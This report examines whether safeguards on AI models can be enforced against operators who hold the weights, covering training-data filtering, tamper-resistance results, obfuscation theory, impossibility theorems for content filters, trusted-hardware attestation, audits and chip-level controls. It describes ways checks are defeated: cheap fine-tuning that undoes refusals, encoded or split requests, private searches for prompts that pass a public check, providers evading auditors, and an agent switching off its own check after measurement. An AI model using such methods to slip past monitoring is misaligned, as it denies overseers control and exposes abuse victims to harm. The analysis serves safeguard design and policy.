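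A model can score 46% on the standard set of biology questions without any knowledge of biology, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test that never showed the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers found no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

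The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not affect them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main alternative in the comparison. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations on harmful material after the model has learned from that material.

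This is the best durability result so far, but a patient attacker could still defeat the safeguard. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at around $200. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the number used in the model's original training. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could go well beyond what O'Brien and colleagues tested. According to the same post, nobody has rigorously studied how the cost of tampering changes with model size.

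Outside researchers also need to scrutinize this result, as they did with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues averaged results across four training attacks with broadly similar settings, while Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each attack but did not study filtered models.

Filtering no longer protected the models when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to read it.

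They also tried to teach the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the forbidden papers with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, possibly because the biology-like text taught them enough to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

Filtering suits dangerous biology because the subject depends on specific facts, which appear in a limited number of documents with a distinctive vocabulary. But writing a threatening message takes no expert knowledge, and a model can learn how to do it from novels, court reports and advice for victims. Filtering out all such text would also remove much of what a model needs to understand human conflict and recognise abuse. O'Brien and colleagues mention two studies of filtering for harmful and toxic text, but both used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

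### Stable Diffusion 2 and the problem of lawful parts

Developers of image models had tried filtering training data earlier. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on a version of LAION's image collection without the pictures that a classifier rated as possibly explicit. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained that the model was bad at drawing people in general, not only nudes, and about two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which used a looser filter on its training data.

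The Stanford study found that people who wanted explicit images could stay with the early version. The safeguard works only if people switch to the new version, but removing nudity had also given artists and other harmless users a reason not to switch.

Even a very accurate filter would face a harder problem with images than with biology, because an image model can combine things it has never seen together. A model that has learned what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen an example. Similarly, a model that has learned from lawful adult nudity and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none.

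Developers still have to remove any CSAM from their training data, because the material is illegal and each copy harms the child in it. But to remove a model's ability to generate CSAM, they would also have to remove lawful images of either nudity or children. For most general image models that means nudity, since a model that could not draw children would be useless for family pictures or children's books. Removing nudity makes the model worse at medical illustration, life drawing and much of the history of art.

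NCII is even harder to prevent by filtering training data, because the user can supply part of the image. Even if a developer removes every picture of a particular woman from the training data, a user can upload her photograph to an image editor, much as a user can give a text model information that was filtered out of its training data.

An operator who holds the weights can also train an adapter to add what the filter took out. It is unclear how much extra work this would take with a filtered image model. O'Brien and colleagues measured the extra work for biology in a language model, but their figure of 10,000 training steps is a poor guide to image models, which still learn about bodies, skin and faces from pictures that no reasonable filter would remove.

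## Theoretical limits on enforcing a check against the operator

Experiments can show that particular safeguards fail, but not that every possible safeguard would. A simple argument goes further. Suppose a system consists of a model $M$ and a separate check $C$, which returns 1 if a reply may go out. For a prompt $x$, the system computes

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } C(x, M(x)) = 1 \\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

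The program has to compute $M(x)$ before checking it, so an operator who can edit the program can print $M(x)$ and skip the check. A better classifier would not help, because the operator could skip even a perfect one just as easily.

A check binds the operator only if the model is useless without it or the operator cannot edit the program. Providers of hosted models rely on the second condition by keeping the weights on their own servers, and some hardware is designed to prevent editing even on a machine that somebody else owns. Making the model useless without the check is more ambitious, because this would have to hold on any computer.

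### Fusing the check and the model

A developer could encrypt the weights and put the key inside a program that always runs the check. But the program has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key and the usable weights both end up in the memory of a computer that the operator controls.

Refusal training comes closer to making the check inseparable from the model, because it leaves no line of code to delete, but further training can still undo it. To enforce the check against the operator, the developer would need a program that computes $S(x)$ for every prompt $x$ without letting anyone recover $M$. Cryptographers call this obfuscation.

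In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined the strongest form of it. An obfuscator $O$ turns a program $P$ into a new program $O(P)$ that computes the same function. The new program should also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anyone who has its code can efficiently compute only what they could have computed by submitting inputs to $P$ and reading the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker $A$ there has to be an efficient simulator $\text{Sim}$ such that

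$$\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] \approx \Pr[\text{Sim}^{P} = 1]$$

Here $A$ has the code of $O(P)$, while $\text{Sim}$ can only send queries to $P$. If a developer could obfuscate a filtered model in this way, an operator with the file would learn no more from it than a customer of a hosted service could.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. They constructed a family of programs for which anyone with a working version, however scrambled, can quickly reconstruct the original source code. By contrast, someone who can only query the program cannot guess even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than chance. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most cryptography relies on.

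The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program only has to be approximately right. Under stronger but widely believed assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, it also holds for threshold circuits of fixed depth. These are essentially neural networks in which each neuron is either on or off, so restricting obfuscation to neural networks would not avoid the problem.

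Still, the theorem does not rule out obfuscating a language model that includes a check. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and obfuscators exist for some narrow classes of program. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) mentions point functions, which respond to a single secret input, much like a password check. A language model is far more complicated, and none of these results establishes whether one could be obfuscated.

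Even with a perfect black box, the operator could search for prompts that get past the check, and there would be no provider to notice or close the account. At the rate testers bypassed Anthropic's cascade, a program making a million attempts on a private machine would succeed about five times. Automated attempts would probably be less skilful than the testers', but the operator could keep making them for the price of the electricity.

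### A weaker kind of obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their theorem does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, which only has to hide which of two equivalent programs the developer started from. For any two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size,

$$\text{if } C_0(x) = C_1(x) \text{ for every } x, \text{ then } O(C_0) \approx_c O(C_1)$$

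The symbol $\approx_c$ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. For example, one program might compute $(a+b)^2$ and another $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. If the developer pads them to the same size and obfuscates one, nobody should be able to tell which one was obfuscated.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build such an obfuscator for programs in general, assuming that four well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Earlier constructions relied on new assumptions, several of which other researchers later broke.

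It is less clear what indistinguishability obfuscation would do for a filtered model. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey, describes a related standard called best-possible obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Efficient indistinguishability obfuscators meet this standard, so they would stop people from extracting the unfiltered model if some way of writing the filtered model can do so, but not otherwise.

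Indistinguishability obfuscation is currently too slow for any practical use. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised in June 2026) still describes it as "far from practical". The paper estimates that its method makes one step of running an obfuscated program at least $2^{118}$ times faster, after which that step takes less than $10^{-31}$% of the total time. If that step then took one nanosecond, the whole computation would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. The estimate is for a basic cryptographic function, which is tiny compared with a language model.

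Future obfuscation methods may need much less computation than current ones. Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, an efficient obfuscator has to add at least on the order of $s/\log s$ gates to some circuits of $s$ gates. For a trillion gates, that is about 2.5% of the original size, times an unknown constant. The known lower bound therefore allows obfuscation with fairly low overhead, and the enormous overhead today comes from the methods people have found so far.

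Security is also less settled than the 2020 result suggests, because a large quantum computer could break one of its four assumptions. The alternatives based on lattice mathematics, which may resist quantum attacks, all rely on new assumptions, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that many of those have already been broken.

A workable obfuscator would also remove much of the reason for releasing weights, since nobody could study or adapt the model inside. Researchers and small companies would have good reasons to prefer an ordinary open-weight model. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) avoids the 2001 impossibility result by adding trusted hardware, but this prevents the operator from editing the program rather than making the model useless without its check.

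### Limits on judging text by its meaning

A determined user may still get past the check even if the operator leaves it in place. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a check could ever prevent this completely. It distinguishes rules about form, such as a ban on a fixed list of slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on threats. A program can always apply a rule about form correctly, but the paper gives two negative results for rules about meaning.

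One limit concerns models that write computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a given kind, unless all programs qualify or none do. No filter can therefore correctly identify every harmful program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also matters more for malicious software than for abusive text.

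The other result covers any text of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes to its reply.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it.
- The filter has only the reply, and its designers do not know which codes the user has.

Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of up to $n$ tokens, and $P$ the set that the filter permits. Under these assumptions, the only consistent rules are

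$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

so the filter has to block everything or permit everything. This is because any harmless sentence could be the coded form of a forbidden one. "The roses are late this year" could be a threat to someone who had agreed on that meaning beforehand, and nothing in the sentence would reveal it.

The theorem is about perfect filters, so it gives no estimate of how many abusive replies a real filter would miss. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that access to a tool for running programs could fix that. The result does not cover a check that also reads the prompt, which is where the user has to explain the code. Someone who wants to insult a former partner is unlikely to go to that trouble, so ordinary filters can still stop a lot of abuse.

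Glukhov and colleagues raise another problem, which arises even without recoding. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Their example is malicious software, but harassment can work in a similar way. A message such as "I saw you at the station today" is ordinary on its own but frightening when a stranger sends one like it every day. A check that judges each reply separately cannot detect the pattern.

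Narrower rules can come with guarantees. *Position* (2024), a later version of the work by Glukhov and colleagues, proposes rules about the form of outputs for this purpose. For example, a bank's chatbot that can only choose from 200 approved replies will never write a threat, but it can't answer questions those replies don't cover. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that no guardrail can be perfect in general, even one that is itself a language model. It also argues that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. Such a monitor could prevent an AI agent from posting on a particular website at all, but allowing only posts that aren't abusive would require a judgment about meaning.

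### Filters with less computing than the model

Most checks are much smaller than the models they guard, because a check as large as the model would roughly double the computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) investigates what this difference in size allows an attacker to do. Its main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a chosen amount of computation.

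Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model for which hostile prompts can elicit harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones. The hostile prompts take about as long to generate as the innocent ones. Ball and colleagues found similar barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

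The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, as when a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum took more than $60 million. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that an outside body imposing a filter may have no access to the model's internals, so the filter should work for every model. That requirement is reasonable if a regulator has to certify a filter for models it cannot inspect, but a company filtering its own model only needs the filter to work on that one.

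Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first's, yet are harmful by some measure. Computing that measure may take far longer than the filter is allowed to run. They give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, where the harm might only become clear later.

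They also point out that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. People can usually recognise a direct threat or an explicit picture in seconds, so the theorem has little bearing on much of the abuse that services try to block. NCII is harder to recognise, but the obstacle is missing information about consent, which more computing can't supply.

These theorems apply to filters that have no access to the model's internals, so they do not rule out Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also recommends using this internal information, but an operator can still switch such a probe off.

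### The cheapest way around a safeguard

Since nobody can yet make a check inseparable from a large model, a safeguard on downloaded weights can only make misuse more expensive. How much more depends on the operator's other options:

$$\text{protection} \leq \min(c_{\text{remove}},\; c_{\text{switch}},\; c_{\text{train}})$$

The three burdens are removing the safeguard, switching to another model that does the job equally well, and training a new one. Each includes time, effort and money, and the burden of removal also includes any damage that tampering does to the model.

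The sums in this table are invented to show how the limit works.

| Situation | Remove | Switch | Train | Most protection possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguard; an equally able unprotected model is free | $200 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Much stronger safeguard; the same free model | $50,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Strong safeguard; the weakest safeguard on a comparable model costs $3,000 to remove | $50,000 | $3,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 |
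| Strong safeguards on all comparable models | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

Between the first two rows, the developer makes its safeguard 250 times as expensive to remove but gains nothing, because an operator would use the free model instead. Stronger safeguards help only when other developers adopt them too, and even then only up to the level of protection on the least protected model.

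Perhaps only one person has to pay the $50,000 in the last row, since that person can then publish the modified model for everyone else to use for free. This is a realistic concern, because Tech Against Terrorism found modified copies of popular models online within three days of release.

Switching to another model takes some effort, because a person has to learn that it exists, find it and get it running. If that takes an evening, a safeguard that takes a year to remove gives no more protection than one that takes two evenings, since the person can switch instead. The effort of switching is a good reason to include basic safeguards, because someone acting in anger may give up well before the evening is over, but it doesn't justify sacrificing much of a model's quality to strengthen them.

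A substitute model often doesn't have to be very good to generate abusive content. A model from several years ago can write a frightening threat, and operators can still use the early version of Stable Diffusion instead of its more restrictive successors. Enforcement can therefore probably achieve less against abuse than against misuse that requires the newest models, such as sophisticated cyberattacks.

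Delaying misuse is more valuable when a model can do something new. Suppose an open-weight video model produces far more convincing footage than any unprotected model, and unprotected models will take eight months to catch up. A safeguard that lasts two months delays misuse by two months, while one that lasts three years delays it by only eight months. Either delay could give platforms time to train detectors on the model's output, or lawmakers time to bring an offence into force.

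Criminal penalties avoid part of the substitution problem. If making certain images is illegal whichever model a person uses, the expected penalty $L$ adds to the cost of every option:

$$\min(c_{\text{remove}} + L,\; c_{\text{switch}} + L,\; c_{\text{train}} + L) = \min(c_{\text{remove}},\; c_{\text{switch}},\; c_{\text{train}}) + L$$

When a free model reduces the first term to zero, $L$ remains, but it is small for someone unlikely to get caught.

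## Prototypes that prove or force a check with trusted hardware

Nobody can yet build a large model that becomes useless when its check is removed. The other way to stop an operator from removing the check is to run the program where the operator cannot edit it. Some chips provide trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate a program from the rest of the machine and, ideally, from the machine's owner. Phones already use them to protect biometric data and cryptographic keys.

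An operator can use trusted hardware to prove to others that a check ran. A developer or chip maker can use it to stop a model from running without the check. Researchers have built working prototypes that prove a check ran, but forcing a check on an unwilling owner is still mostly a proposal, except on locked devices such as phones.

### How an operator proves that a check ran

A Telegram user chatting with a bot cannot tell whether its operator runs the advertised safety check. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) present a system that lets the operator prove this without revealing the rest of the bot. They tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which is a program that lets a language model use tools and send messages.

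The proof relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text, and changing even one character of the original gives a completely different hash. The system works as follows:

1. The operator puts a public, open-source check inside a wrapper program, $f$, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent.
2. The TEE loads $f$ and records its hash, $m$. This step is called measurement.
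3. The operator loads the private agent, including its secret instructions. The measurement does not cover the agent, so nobody else needs to see it.
4. A user sends a message, $x$. The wrapper runs the agent under the check and produces a reply, $r$.
5. The wrapper computes a hash of the message and reply together, $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$. The TEE signs $m$ and $d$ with a key that the operator cannot read.
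6. The user receives the reply and the signed statement, called an attestation.

The user then checks three things:

$$\text{signature valid}, \qquad m = \text{Hash}(f_{\text{public}}), \qquad d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

The signature shows that a genuine TEE produced the statement. The value of $m$ shows that the TEE ran the published wrapper with the published check, and $d$ ties the statement to this message and reply.

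Jin and colleagues simulated three ways of cheating. They changed a line of the check's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests are good evidence that the software has no obvious bug, but hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes. Jin and colleagues did not test an attack on the TEE itself.

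### What the proof costs

The researchers ran the wrapper in Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE on Amazon's cloud service. They tried two checks, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which looks up factual claims on the web.

| Task | Ordinary machine | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
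| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Generating an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. With Llama Guard, the total time rose from about 2.5 seconds to 3.5. Most of the delay came from encryption and from routing network traffic out of the TEE. Reply times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. A chatbot's users would probably tolerate this delay.

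The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small machine that can run the agent without a TEE. That is 18.5 times as much, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps a whole operating system and all the check's software in memory. An operator who already rents a machine of that size would pay much less extra. The $140 a month might be too much for a hobbyist but would be a minor expense for a company.

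Neither price includes running the language model. The agent sent its prompts to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside service. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text to that service and acted on the answer, but users still have to trust the service to run the real Llama Guard. An operator could remove the need for that trust by running the classifier inside the TEE, but would then need a more powerful machine.

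### A proof of execution is not a proof of safety

In the test with Llama Guard, the check caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the content it missed could still carry a valid attestation. The check also raised about 38 false alarms for every 54 correct ones. Jin and colleagues say that operators should not advertise the system as proof of safety, because it proves only that the check ran.

A dishonest operator can exploit the difference. Because the check has to be open source for users to compute the expected value of $m$, the operator can also download it and search in private for instructions that make the agent write harmful replies the check accepts. Every such reply then comes with a genuine proof, which could lead users to trust a bot they would otherwise have doubted.

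The wrapper can also fail if the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, because the agent might switch off the check after the measurement without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text instructions, which cannot execute anything. This is sensible, but it rules out many of the custom tools that make an agent worth keeping secret.

If a check is public and judges only the finished reply, a user could run it themselves without any proof from the operator. A proof is more useful if the check also examines things the user never receives, such as the agent's tool calls, or if the user has no practical way to run a classifier. Each proof covers only the reply it comes with, so an operator could still run an unchecked copy of the bot for customers who never ask for a proof.

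### Zero-knowledge proofs and statistical audits

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company behind the TEE. In Jin and colleagues' system, that company is Amazon, which measures the program and protects the signing key. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware company. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply from the given input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights.

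Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for all the arithmetic the model performs. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so a 500-token reply involves about 8 trillion. According to Ansari, the overhead for the largest models is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. With a thousandfold overhead, a three-second reply would take fifty minutes. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but none of the four large providers in Ansari's survey offers them.

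Some researchers prove only selected parts of a computation to reduce the computing power required. A content check would suit this approach because it is usually much smaller than the model. The provider would prove that the check approved a reply without proving which model wrote it. That would often be enough for abusive content, because a threat is equally harmful whichever model wrote it.

Statistical audits are far cheaper. An auditor can test which model a provider serves by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the replies. Models pick tokens partly at random, so the auditor needs many replies to find a systematic difference. To test for a missing check, the auditor can send prompts that the check should block. If the provider skips the check on 1% of requests, and the auditor can recognise each skip, 300 requests give a 95% chance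 of catching at least one. But a provider that recognises the auditor's account can run the check on those 300 requests and skip it for everyone else. An auditor who tests for CSAM also faces the same legal risk as a developer who does.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom or what the user has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | A known program handled this reply | The chip maker or cloud company | About 25–38% more time in Jin and colleagues' test |
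| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model, or part of it, produced this result | The cryptography | Orders of magnitude more computing |
| Statistical audit | The service usually behaves as claimed | The provider's failure to recognise the auditor | The price of the test requests |

### Who would ask for a proof

All three methods depend on an outside party who wants evidence and can refuse to deal with an operator who doesn't provide it. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers could insist on attestations. A regulator could demand them from hosted services that have to show adequate safeguards, and a payment processor could require them from the businesses it serves. Someone who generates abusive images at home has no customers who would ask for evidence. The people in the images have good reason to want a check, but they usually don't know that the operator exists.

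A service that caters to abusive users has the same advantage, because its customers want unchecked output and would see proof of a working filter as a reason to leave.

Ansari's taxonomy rates how ready different methods are and how well they withstand the twelve kinds of adversary. Four of the methods use cryptography to produce evidence of what ran:

| Method | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
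|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | 2 to 3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Signatures on an agent's tool calls and reasoning | Available now | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The signatures do best, partly because two providers already use them. But they only let a provider confirm that its own model produced a tool call or a piece of reasoning. No provider yet offers a version that outsiders can verify, and the signatures don't show that anyone checked the content for abuse.

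TEE attestation is close to deployment because cloud companies already sell the underlying hardware. According to Ansari, the remaining step is for model providers to decide to offer it to their customers. Attestation would help most against someone who secretly substitutes a retrained model, because the substitution changes the measurement. An output filter might not detect the substitution, since the model could have been retrained to avoid triggering it.

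Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs its own servers, and says the other three, including attestation, offer partial protection. The individual ratings are rough, though. Ansari considers attestation adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, even though a defence that stops the stronger deployer should also stop the weaker one.

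The ratings leave out models that run on a consumer's own machine. Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all" for these models and looks to hardware controls instead. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sorts twenty such controls by whether they monitor chip use, verify claims about it, or enforce rules.

### Devices that run only approved software

The most familiar way to force a rule on a device's owner is to make the device reject altered software. Many personal computers have Secure Boot, which checks the signature on the startup software before running it. Phones and game consoles often go further and refuse to run any operating system the manufacturer has not signed.

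A phone maker that supplies a language model with its operating system can put a content check in the same signed software. Apps then send their prompts to the operating system and receive only replies that have passed the check. The model runs on the owner's phone, perhaps offline, but the manufacturer still controls the program and so is, in practice, the operator.

This protection covers only the manufacturer's own model. An app could include a different model with no check, unless the manufacturer bans such apps from its store and blocks installation from anywhere else. Locked phones can keep a built-in assistant from producing abuse for casual users, which is worth doing, but they have little effect on someone willing to download an open-weight model to a laptop.

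### Encrypting the weights until the check is in place

A developer could instead let people run a model on their own servers without giving them usable weights. It would send the weights in encrypted form, and the customer's machine would have to earn the key:

1. The customer starts the developer's approved program, including its check, inside a TEE.
2. The TEE sends the developer an attestation containing the program's measurement.
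3. If the measurement is right, the developer sends a decryption key that only this TEE can read.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering prompts.

If the customer deletes the check, the measurement changes and the TEE never receives the key. Unlike an ordinary computer, the TEE is also supposed to hide the key and the decrypted weights from the customer.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing, the general name for this use of TEEs, as a way for companies to run secret models on machines they do not own. The paper focuses mainly on theft of the weights, but the same arrangement could also stop an operator from removing a content check. It could replace open weights for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers and does not mind the developer's restrictions, but not for researchers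 who want to examine or retrain the model.

Speed has been an obstacle because most TEEs protect programs on a computer's main processor (CPU), while large models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests of DeepSeek's models in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs. NVIDIA now offers confidential computing on its H100 and B200 data-centre GPUs. Researchers have also tried keeping a small part of the model in the TEE and sending the heavy computation, in disguised form, to an ordinary GPU. One such system, DistilLock, runs on the user's own device, and its security depends on the disguise as well as on the TEE.

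Physical security is a harder problem. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) mostly protect a program from other software and remote attackers, but an operator at home can open the case and connect equipment to the circuit board. Researchers with physical access have already broken current trusted hardware. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced TEE systems rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the model's weights.

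A single successful attacker could defeat the scheme for everyone by publishing the decrypted weights. If a developer sends an encrypted model to 1,000 customers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of extracting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

A developer could improve these odds by choosing its customers carefully, but the more selective it is, the less the arrangement resembles an open release.

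### The missing parts of a secure weight module

To resist stronger attackers, Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation on them. A TEE shares a chip with general-purpose software, but the module would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to process a prompt. With much less software, attackers would have fewer places to look for flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended.

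Nobody has built one that can run a large model. Gekker and colleagues list the parts that engineers still have to develop:

- **An interface that leaks little about the weights.** Someone who can send enough prompts can train another model on the replies until it behaves similarly. The device might have to return less information, add noise or look for suspicious patterns of requests.
- **A processor that can only run models.** It would keep the weights in memory that can be written once, separate from prompts and replies, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy them.
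- **Tamper resistance against states.** The current standard for secure hardware, FIPS 140-3, was not written with such attackers explicitly in mind. Leading firms estimate that the necessary protection would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.
- **Attestation, keys and updates.** Somebody has to hold the keys, and the manufacturer has to be able to repair the device's software without creating an opening for attackers.

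Combining these parts would then take more work, so the finished device is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest it should slow a model by less than 10%.

Developers revise content checks much more often than they redesign hardware, so a permanent check would soon be out of date. If the developer can update the check, attackers can target the update process, and each new version changes the measurement that outsiders expect. Even if the check works perfectly, someone can train another model on the device's permitted replies. That model is an ordinary file of weights, which its owner can retrain to produce forbidden replies.

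The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. Neither was among their ten most cost-effective priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. For a company protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the expense may still be reasonable. It is much harder to justify for preventing harassment, because an old, unprotected model can also produce it.

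### Chips that need a licence

Encrypting the weights protects only models whose developers choose to do it. A more ambitious idea is to build a restriction into the chip, so that it applies to any model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full speed only with a valid digital licence. A meter on the chip measures the chip's work, and when the licensed amount runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

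The owner may try to cheat, so the design has to prevent several obvious tricks:

- The licensing authority signs each licence with a secret key. The chip can check the signature, which stops the owner from writing a licence of their own.
- Licences have rising serial numbers, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. This stops the owner from reusing an old licence.
- Each licence names one chip, so the owner cannot copy it to a thousand others.

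Parts of this already exist. For example, Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. The licences can work offline because the chip checks the signature itself.

A meter records how much a chip computes, so it cannot distinguish abusive content from any other output. O'Gara and colleagues list measures such as clock cycles, energy use and the amount of data moved to memory. A licence for $10^{15}$ clock cycles would last a little over a week on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second. If a picture takes five seconds, the chip could make about 130,000 in that time, and the meter reading would be the same whether they showed landscapes or a former partner undressed. Licensing was designed for problems in which quantity matters, such as the training of very large models or the use of smuggled chips.

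To force a content check, the chip would also have to recognise the program. The manufacturer could give the chip a list of approved measurements and make it refuse to run anything else. This might work for a data-centre chip that runs a few known programs. On a home computer, the list would have to exclude programming languages, because an approved language could run an unapproved model. A computer that cannot run its owner's programs would be useless to students, scientists and software developers.

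A more flexible proposal, FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules about its use. Authorised parties could update the rules later, and different groups could hold that authority, from the chip's owner to a group of states. Gomes, who supports the idea, suggests starting with three rules:

- The chip keeps a signed record of any training run above a set size.
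- The most capable models run only on registered machines, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
- Each chip regularly confirms that it is following the rules, and loses some of its abilities if it fails to do so.

None of these rules involves checking what a model produces, and they would miss most attempts to remove a safeguard by retraining. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undermine a model's refusal training. A run that small would be far below any reasonable threshold, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean recording almost every training run by students and small businesses.

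### Who would control the hardware

Gomes acknowledges that governments could use hardware controls to monitor legitimate research, suppress a favoured company's competitors or deny computing to political opponents. A chip that can block an unlicensed model could also block one that writes satire about the government. A rule to prevent CSAM would have very broad support, but the mechanism would remain, and a later government could use it to prohibit something else.

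Privacy is a related concern, because a device has to examine people's prompts or pictures to judge their content. Checking them inside the chip is better than sending everything to a company, and the chip could report only whether it had followed the rules. O'Gara and colleagues still want limits on what outsiders can learn and how they can act on it, to protect chip owners' trade secrets and citizens' privacy. Owners would also have to trust a component designed so that they can't inspect or alter it while it runs.

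The manufacturers would gain power too. Gomes notes that the most advanced AI chips depend essentially on NVIDIA's designs and TSMC's factories. If one company or country could switch chips off remotely, buyers in other countries, even allied ones, might avoid them. The controls would then cover fewer machines, and countries that could not find an alternative would become more dependent on a foreign supplier.

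Gomes therefore attaches several conditions. Restricting or disabling a chip should require signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. Every licence and enforcement action should go into a tamper-evident log that independent auditors can examine. The rules should expire unless the responsible bodies renew them. Civil society groups should have formal seats in the oversight system and the right to challenge decisions. Verification standards should be open, so that no single manufacturer controls them.

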